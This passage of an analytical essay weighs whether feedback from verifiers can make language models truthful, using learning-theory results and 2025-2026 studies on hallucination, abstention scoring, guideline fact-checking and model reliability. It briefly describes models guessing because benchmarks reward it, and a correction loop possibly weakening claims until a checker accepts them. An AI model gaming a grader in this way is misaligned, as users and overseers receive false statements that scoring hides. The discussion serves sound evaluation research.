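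Li and colleagues went further and allowed examples that fit no candidate. Whichever candidate we use as the standard, their learner must make only slightly more false statements than the examples contain. For a class of Littlestone dimension d, the excess over T outputs is at most the square root of dT log₂(1 + T/d), up to a constant factor. With d = 1 and a million outputs, the excess is at most about 4,500 if the constant is one. If 5% of the examples are false, the guarantee allows about 54,500 false outputs. It limits how much worse than its examples the learner can be, but does not require it to be any better.

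### A few wrong verdicts

Feedback makes generation much more robust. Hanneke and colleagues show that a learner with feedback can cope with finitely many wrong verdicts and any number of false examples.

The learner that works through a countable inner-cover shows how this is possible. It changes sets only when a verifier reports a mistake, so false examples cannot mislead it. A wrong verdict can make it abandon a good set, but it returns to earlier sets because it goes through the list in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on. After the last wrong verdict, only real mistakes make it move on, so it either stops making them or returns to a good set and stays there. The same method works for the class with the signal, which a single false example made impossible. The cover for that class consists of list A and, for each n, the part of list B from the nth statement on.

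Wrong verdicts do more harm to identification. If each statement gets only one verdict, a wrong "false" on statement 5 produces the same labels that a perfect verifier would give for K₅. A model that follows this verdict loses one true statement. A wrong "true" is worse for truthfulness, because the model then keeps a false statement.

Stephan (1996), in *Noisy Inference and Oracles*, considered feedback that gives each statement the right verdict infinitely often and a wrong one only finitely often. Stephan had in mind scientists who rely on computer simulations and discover the errors years later, when better computers repeat the work. A model that follows the most frequent verdict on each statement is eventually right about any given statement.

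But this is not enough to identify the truth set in the at-most-one-false example. The adversary goes through the statements again and again, marking statement 1 false and the others true, until the learner guesses K₁. From then on it marks statement 1 true and statement 2 false until the learner guesses K₂, and so on. The adversary marks each statement false only finitely often, so all the statements are true, but the learner never settles on a guess. Stephan proved that a learner can identify a class from such verdicts exactly when a learner that also had the answer to every halting question could identify it from correct labels with a single, final guess. The example fails this test because no finite set of labels justifies a final guess of K₀.

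### Random errors and repeated errors

Suppose a verifier is wrong 10% of the time and its errors are independent, even when it checks the same statement again. If it checks a statement five times, the majority verdict will be wrong about 0.9% of the time. With eleven checks, this falls to about 0.03%.

If the verifier checks every statement on an infinite list the same number of times, the majority verdict will still be wrong for infinitely many statements. The verifier can avoid this by checking later statements more times. With an error rate of 10%, the probability that a majority of m verdicts is wrong is at most 0.6ᵐ. If the verifier checks statement n about 4 ln n times, which is 56 times for the millionth statement, the expected number of wrong majorities on the whole list is less than two. With probability one, only finitely many are wrong, and the learner of Hanneke and colleagues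 can handle finitely many errors.

Angluin and Laird (1988) showed in *Learning From Noisy Examples* that a learner with finitely many candidates can choose the one that disagrees with the fewest labels, without needing repeated checks of the same statement. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the truth set disagrees with about 10% of them. A candidate that is wrong about 5% of the statements disagrees with about 14%, because the candidate is wrong and the label right in 4.5% of cases, and the candidate is right and the label wrong in 9.5%. With enough labels, the learner can detect this difference.

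The difference shrinks as the error rate approaches one half, where the labels contain no information. At a 40% error rate, the learner needs about 16 times as many labels as at 10%. The learner does not need to know the error rate in advance, as long as it is below one half. However, Angluin and Laird found that searching for the candidate with the fewest disagreements is intractable in general.

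These methods depend on errors being independent. *Comparison Based Learning From Weak Oracles* (2018) calls this assumption unrealistic when a learner asks a person the same question several times. Someone who believes a popular misconception will probably give the same wrong verdict each time. Suppose a verifier always misjudges 2% of statements and makes random errors on the rest, so that its total error rate is 10%. Taking the majority verdict of five checks lowers the rate to about 2.5%, but no number of checks can lower it below 2%. If the verifier always misjudges the same 10% of statements, repetition does not help.

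Learning theorists study a worst case called malicious noise, in which an adversary controls some share of the examples. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, no learner can guarantee an error rate of ε, however many examples it gets, if this share is at least ε/(1 + ε). For an error rate of 10%, the threshold is one in eleven.

To see why, suppose two candidates disagree about a tenth of the genuine examples. Of every eleven examples, on average ten are genuine, and one of those is about a disputed statement. The adversary uses the eleventh to give a disputed statement the opposite label. The learner then gets equal evidence for both candidates, and if it picks the wrong one, its error rate is 10%. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes more generally that many efficient learning algorithms can reach any desired accuracy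 despite random label errors, but that in several adversarial models the noise rate is essentially a lower limit on the learner's error rate.

### Learning what the verifier accepts

Suppose a verifier always gives the same verdict on the same statement, and let V be the set of statements it accepts. Its labels are then a complete and consistent stream of examples for V. If V is one of the candidates, Gold's learner will identify V, even if V is not the truth set K. The resulting model asserts every false statement the verifier accepts and none of the true ones it rejects.

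Suppose statement 5 is false, but the verifier accepts it and everything else on the list. The labels are then the same as they would be if statement 5 were true. The learner guesses K₀, makes no mistakes according to the verifier, and asserts statement 5 forever. Neither more verdicts from this verifier nor a better learner would change this. If the same verifier is used to test the model and finds no errors in 3,000 random answers, the model probably disagrees with the verifier only rarely, but it could still be wrong often.

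The learner can detect a problem only if the labels fit no candidate, for example when the verifier rejects both statement 5 and statement 9. Even then, the learner cannot tell whether the verifier is wrong or more than one statement is false.

A different kind of evidence, such as a measurement or a verifier that makes different errors, can show where V and K differ. If two verifiers each accept 10% of false statements and their errors are independent, only 1% of false statements will get past both. If both rely on the same reference book, the figure could be as high as 10%.

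### Statements that nobody checks

Suppose two possible truth sets differ only on statements that nobody ever checks. Every verdict is the same in both cases, so any learner makes the same guesses in both and is wrong in at least one case, however many verdicts it receives.

A learner that knows how the statements are related can sometimes work out whether the unchecked ones are true. Suppose again that a statement is false exactly when its number is a multiple of some unknown m, but verifiers check only the even-numbered statements. If the first one they mark false is statement 4, then m is 4, and the learner can work out that all the odd-numbered statements are true. If the first is statement 14, m could be 7 or 14. The verdicts on even-numbered statements are the same in both cases, so the learner can never find out whether statements 7, 21, 35 and so on are true.

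A learner can still become truthful by leaving out unchecked statements. In an example from Kleinberg and Wei, the one false statement has an odd number, and the learner sees only even-numbered statements as examples. It cannot identify the false statement, but it can exclude statement 1, then 1 and 3, then 1, 3 and 5, and so on. Once it has excluded the false one, all the statements it has left are true. Their learner does something similar for every countable class by naming only what a finite group of candidates has in common.

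A test also cannot measure errors in answers that verifiers are unable to judge. Suppose they cannot judge a fifth of a model's answers, and 3,000 random checks of the rest find no errors. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is about one in 1,000 for the answers they can judge, but just over 20% for all answers together, because every answer they cannot judge could be false. Three million more such checks would still leave the overall limit at about 20%. Training on these verdicts has the same weakness, since a model that makes errors only in answers verifiers cannot judge scores as well as one that makes none.

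### Facts that change

Many statements, such as those about who holds an office or what something costs, can be true one year and false the next. Old verdicts then become wrong, and the learner may have no candidate that fits every verdict. Adding dates solves part of the problem. The statement "the bridge was open on 1 March 2026" has a fixed truth value, so it can belong to a fixed truth set. But yesterday's verdict does not settle whether the bridge is open today.

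Suppose a model answers questions about a million facts, 1% of them change each year, and corrections reach the model after 30 days on average. About 27.4 facts change each day, so about 820 answers are out of date at any time. That number stays roughly constant because corrections remove old errors as fast as changes create new ones. Cutting the average delay to 15 days would halve the number of outdated answers, but it would fall to zero only if every correction arrived at the moment the fact changed.

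If verifiers recheck every fact at regular intervals, they must check each one every 60 days to find changes an average of 30 days after they happen. That takes about 16,700 checks a day to find 27 changes.

Following the majority of several verdicts reduces random errors, but it can also leave more answers out of date. Suppose the verifiers are wrong at random 10% of the time. If the model follows the latest verdict on each fact, the verifiers' errors alone make about 100,000 answers wrong at any time. Following the majority of the last five verdicts reduces this to about 8,600. But after a fact changes, the new verdicts usually don't outnumber the old ones until the third check, which comes 150 days after the change on average. As a result, about 4,100 answers are out of date at any time, compared with 820 when the model follows the latest verdict. Using more verdicts would reduce the random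 errors further but lengthen the delay, unless the verifiers also checked more often.

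## How far the correction of language models meets the conditions

Gold's learner keeps every verdict it has received and can revise its whole guess after each one. Developers correct language models less systematically. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of correction: correction during training, which changes the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output); correction while the model is writing an answer; and post-hoc correction, which revises a finished answer without changing the parameters. The claim that correction will make a model truthful is mainly about training. Several detailed studies from 2026 measured post-hoc correction instead, so they are good evidence about the quality of verdicts but weaker evidence about what a model learns from them.

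### The errors that pretraining leaves

Correction starts from a pretrained model. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that such a model will make errors about arbitrary facts even if its training data are flawless. An arbitrary fact is one that no rule connects with other facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday.

The proof assumes that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. A language model is calibrated in this sense if the pieces of information it produces with a given probability occur, on average, about that often in real text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because it rewards good prediction, and rescaling an uncalibrated model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

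Suppose the training data mention birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these mentions are the only one for that person. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about 20% of further mentions would concern people whose birthdays are missing from the data. A calibrated model gives such birthdays about the same share of its output. It can only guess the dates, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for each person, so about 20% of the birthdays it produces will be false. The argument does not apply to facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, or that follow a rule, such as sums. *Innovation* (2026) derives further lower bounds and notes that one version of the result gives no meaningful bound when the training data are too large relative to the number of statements missing from them.

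Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that respond to prompts and may answer "I don't know". They compared producing true statements with telling true statements from false ones. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| members. Half of a test consists of true statements drawn from the training distribution, and half of errors drawn at random from E. The model "accepts" a statement if it would produce it with a probability above 1/|E|. It can fail the test in two ways:

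1. It accepts an error. That error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test but more than 1/|E| of the model's output, so it counts at least twice as much in the output as in the test.
2. It rejects a true statement. The rejected true statements make up twice as large a share of real text as of the test, and a calibrated model gives that same share of its output to statements it rejects. The true ones can take up at most |V|/|E| of this, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors.

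The model's error rate is therefore at least twice its failure rate on the test, minus |V|/|E| and minus a term for its miscalibration. If it cannot tell true from false at all on some subject, it fails nearly half of the test, and nearly everything it produces on that subject is false.

These errors are hard to correct because they have no common pattern. A verdict on one person's birthday gives no information about anyone else's, so, like the patching learner, developers who want the right dates need a separate label for each person. But a model could learn from many such verdicts that its dates for obscure people are usually wrong, and stop giving them.

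### Abstaining and what it costs

Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. Their counterexample is a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". This program never hallucinates, which the theorem allows because the program is not calibrated. In *why language models hallucinate*, a web article about the paper, OpenAI also says that hallucination is not inevitable, but expects that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable.

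The reply is correct, but it only shows that a truthful model can exist. For correction to produce one, the feedback has to make abstaining worthwhile. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. They argue that guessing persists because developers use such scores to choose models and training methods.

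Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version in *Nature*, tested how these scores treat a simple filter. Four leading models from late 2025 answered 4,326 short factual questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and withheld its answer if they were not. The published scores imply these approximate results, without and with the filter:

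| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The filter removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and one third for Claude Opus 4.5. Many errors remained because a model can give the same wrong answer twice. The filter also removed some of every model's right answers, so a developer who looks only at accuracy has a reason to reject it. If the scoring deducts a point for each error, all four models score higher with the filter.

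Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can decide whether to risk a guess. With a penalty of three points, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. Yet with penalties of three or nine points, all four unfiltered models had negative total scores, worse than if they had answered nothing, although the instructions explained the scoring.

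The experiment supports the argument that accuracy scores discourage abstention, but it does not measure how much of today's hallucination those scores have caused. The filter also does not retrain the model, and training might reduce errors while losing fewer right answers than the filter does, or more. The experiment does reveal a gap in the formal account, where a learner can pursue truth alone. A benchmark can grade every answer correctly and still encourage false statements, because it scores a false answer no lower than an honest "I don't know".

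### A fixed truth that the model can represent

Premise 1 requires a fixed truth set that is among the learner's candidates. Clinical guidelines are a favourable case because they state exact thresholds in writing. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about four European guidelines from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into single claims and checked them against passages from the guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the rejected claims, in up to three rounds. The experiment used four ways of finding passages, with three runs of each, and produced 1,920 final answers.

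The checker rejected 606 claims in the first round, and the researchers audited all of them by hand. Fifty were correct according to another source and did not directly contradict the guidelines. Another 37 followed a different edition of a guideline. So the verdict on about 14% of the rejected claims depended on which document was used as the standard for truth.

Ordinary conversation is less precise. Kalai and colleagues mention a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and a model that answers about mobile phones. The answer may be true of one kind and false of the other, and the prompt doesn't show which the user meant. A biography with one wrong date is also hard to classify as true or false. If we count the whole text as false, we treat it the same as a biography that is wrong throughout.

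The other half of the premise is about what a model can represent. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old type of language model that chooses each word based only on the two words before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model must treat them alike. If they are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time, however often people correct it.

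Modern models can use far more of the text, but some of their errors may have a similar cause. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" has two or three Ds. Such models process text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D. A different procedure could therefore produce the right answer, although corrections to V3 might not have led to it.

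Premise 1 is partly met. Many factual questions have a stable answer that a model can represent. But many everyday statements are neither clearly true nor clearly false, and nobody can list the candidates that a neural network's training takes into account.

### Which errors come up for checking

Premise 2, that every false statement eventually comes up for checking, is hard to meet even for a single document. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) write in *DeepFact* that checking one claim in an AI-written research report can take hours, and that a report may contain hundreds of claims. They sampled 40 claims per report for their study, favouring important and risky ones.

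People also overlook errors in texts they have checked. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined 500 summaries labelled factually consistent in an earlier dataset. A language model suggested possible errors, and human annotators reviewed the suggestions and found factual inconsistencies in 128 of the summaries. Judging a text as a whole can therefore leave individual false statements unexamined.

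In the cardiology study, the audit confirmed 59 distinct errors. A single run of the checker found 36% to 41% of them, depending on how it searched the guidelines, while three runs together found 71% to 80%. Repeating the check costs a few cents per question. But the 59 errors include only those that at least one run flagged, so if there were errors that no run flagged, the checker found a smaller share of all errors than these percentages.

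A doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims, without seeing the models' verdicts, to look for errors that the checker had missed, and found five that were wrong. Masimov and colleagues adjusted for how they had chosen the sample and estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). This would mean about 450 errors among 14,274 accepted claims, or roughly one for every four answers. They also report that correction reduced the share of final answers with genuine errors to 1.7%, but that figure counts only errors that the checker was still rejecting at the end, not those it had accepted.

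All five missed errors were small shifts, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. These are easy to overlook but could still affect a treatment decision.

Premise 2 is partly met for narrow subjects with a written standard, but it is not met for open-ended use. In the formal game, each statement on the list eventually comes up, whereas in open-ended use, users keep inventing new prompts and developers check only a small sample of the answers.

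### How often the verdicts are right

People can judge models' responses very consistently when they have the right answers. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators checked the responses of 17 models against verified answers and supporting evidence. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.94 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Both annotators used the same verified answers, so an error in those answers could have misled them both.

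Verdicts are much less reliable when the verifier has to find the evidence. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists to check AI-written reports in fields where they had published research. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests. The researchers had planted an error in four fifths of these, and the rest were narrow claims they had confirmed against the cited source. The specialists knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. They still judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly, when rejecting all of them would have scored about 80%.

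The specialists did better when they had an argument to assess. In later rounds, an AI verifier that disagreed with the current label presented its evidence, and a specialist decided whether that evidence was stronger than the existing justification. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden tests had risen greatly, to 90.9%, but planted errors may differ from the ones models make by themselves.

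In the cardiology study, only 45% to 51% of the claims that the checker rejected were real errors. Of the 606 rejected claims, 235 agreed with the guidelines. GPT-5.4, which had written the answers, later judged claims against the same passages. It rejected 113 of those 235 correct claims, but only 11 of 300 claims that the first checker had accepted. The two models' mistakes were therefore far from independent. Disagreement between the models was still a useful warning. Among the accepted claims in the doctor's sample, 27% of those GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong, compared with 2% of the others.

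Wrong verdicts also created new errors. The audit grouped the wrongly rejected claims into 75 distinct ones, and 15 of these became false when GPT-5.4 rewrote them. The final answers contained 49 genuine errors that the checker still rejected, and correction had introduced 17 of them (35%).

Premise 3 is nearly met when a verifier has a reliable answer to compare with, and only partly met otherwise. For some goals, the theory allows a finite number of wrong verdicts, but these studies found wrong verdicts at a steady rate, and some recurred when another model checked the same claim.

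### What a model does with feedback

A correct verdict helps only if the model uses it. Two studies from 2026 measured whether models do so within a single conversation or task. Neither study retrained a model, so they don't show what would happen in the next conversation.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend asked models to improve flawed answers with and without feedback. They planted some flaws, for instance by swapping cause and effect, and used artificial feedback on these. They took others from logs of real conversations in which users had complained. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the planted problems with feedback and 86.3% without it, while the smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without. On the real conversations, Gemini fixed 89% with feedback and 70% without, and Qwen fixed 53% with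 feedback and 26% without.

Feedback clearly helped on the planted flaws. The figures for real conversations are less certain because they rely on a model's labels of whether each problem was resolved, and these agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted flaws). Much of the real feedback also did not address whether an answer was true. A screening model classified only 48% of it as applicable to everyone who asked the same question. The rest included personal preferences, such as a user's wish for a vegan recipe.

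Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at cases where the answer revised with feedback solved the problem and the one revised without feedback did not. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two answers without seeing the feedback. On the real conversations, it preferred the answer that solved the problem in only 34% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54% of Qwen's, and otherwise chose the other answer or called a tie. Developers who used such a judge to select training examples could discard many of the corrections that users had supplied.

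The other study, *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, August 2026), found that feedback can make a model more likely to repeat a mistake. It tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, as agents that issued commands to other programs. When a command fails, the software around an agent usually adds the command and the error message to the text the model reads next. When the models had four commands to choose from, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 afterwards.

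To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that did not indicate whether the command had worked. This alone produced 83% of the effect. Language models tend to copy text they have just read, and in these models that tendency outweighed the information that the command had failed. Telling the models not to repeat the command did not help. Replacing the command's exact wording with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the failed attempt and starting again increased exact repetition, because the model was then given the same text that had led to the mistake.

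Gold's learner never returns to a guess that the evidence has refuted, whereas these small models became more likely to return to one. The copying effect was weaker in the larger models that Gumaan tested, so the result may not hold for leading models, which are far larger.

### Whether corrections last

When a user corrects a model in a conversation, the model's parameters don't change. The correction is lost when the conversation ends unless the system stores it or developers use it in training. Premise 4 is about what happens after that.

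Suppose a model gives the wrong opening year for a bridge, and developers retrain it on the right one. The model should still give the right year after later rounds of training. It should also get facts that follow from the year right, such as the bridge's age, and it should not start giving wrong years for other bridges. A study that only repeats the original question does not properly test any of these conditions.

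There is some evidence that more retraining does not always reduce errors. Kalai and colleagues (2025) cite a finding by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) that training a model on new information can at first lower its hallucination rate and later raise it. They also cite evidence that RLHF and similar methods have reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. These results are compatible, since training may remove a widespread misconception and still encourage the model to guess about obscure facts. Both concern overall rates, so they do not establish whether a particular correction lasts.

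Unlike the learner in the formal game, a neural network also has limited memory, because it must store everything it learns in a fixed number of parameters. Kalai and Vempala's statistical argument does not predict that models will invent references to articles, since most real references appear many times in the training data. They suggest limited capacity as one possible reason why models do so anyway. They see this as a reason to let a model consult a database of facts when it answers, even if the database contains nothing beyond the training data. Such a database could also store corrections permanently, but these would carry over to related statements only if the model drew the right conclusions from what it looked up.

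A theoretical result also suggests that the form the corrected model may take matters. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, by Steve Hanneke, Adam Kalai and colleagues, studies a learner that receives random true examples and can ask a verifier whether an output is invalid. The learner must fit the examples well while almost never producing anything invalid. If the final model must come from the class of models it started with, the learner often needs exponentially many questions. If the final model may have a different form, polynomially many are enough, though Kalai and colleagues note that the method still takes too much computation. Retraining a network resembles the exponential case, since the network's structure stays the same, while adding a filter or a database resembles the polynomial one. The comparison is loose because the theorem is about the worst case.

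This evidence does not show whether retraining meets premise 4. Finitely many corrections may well be enough for errors that follow a pattern. For arbitrary facts, a model can generalise from corrections only by learning when to abstain.

### Right once and right every time

The theory describes a model by the set G of statements it would make, so a statement is either in the set or not. A real model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. A small change in the question's wording can also change the answer.

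*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, their average fell to 86%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Yet all five could solve every group when given several attempts.

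Most of these five models' failures were therefore not due to a lack of ability. The figures do not estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built the groups from questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are weaker evidence about factual knowledge than about reliability in general.

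Inconsistent answers make premise 2 harder to meet. If a model answers a question wrongly 3% of the time, a verifier who asks it once will probably see no error. By the 3/n rule for clean samples, the verifier would have to ask about 100 times to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A correct answer therefore shows only that the model was right that time, and it may still answer the same question falsely later.

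It also makes it harder to tell when correction is complete. The correction procedure in the cardiology study ended early once the checker no longer rejected any claim. This happened in 85% to 95% of cases, but Masimov and colleagues stress that it does not mean the answer was correct. The model might have fixed the error or weakened the claim until the checker accepted it, or the checker might have missed an error. None of these studies provides a certificate that a model is free of error, so the fifth part of the claim is not met.
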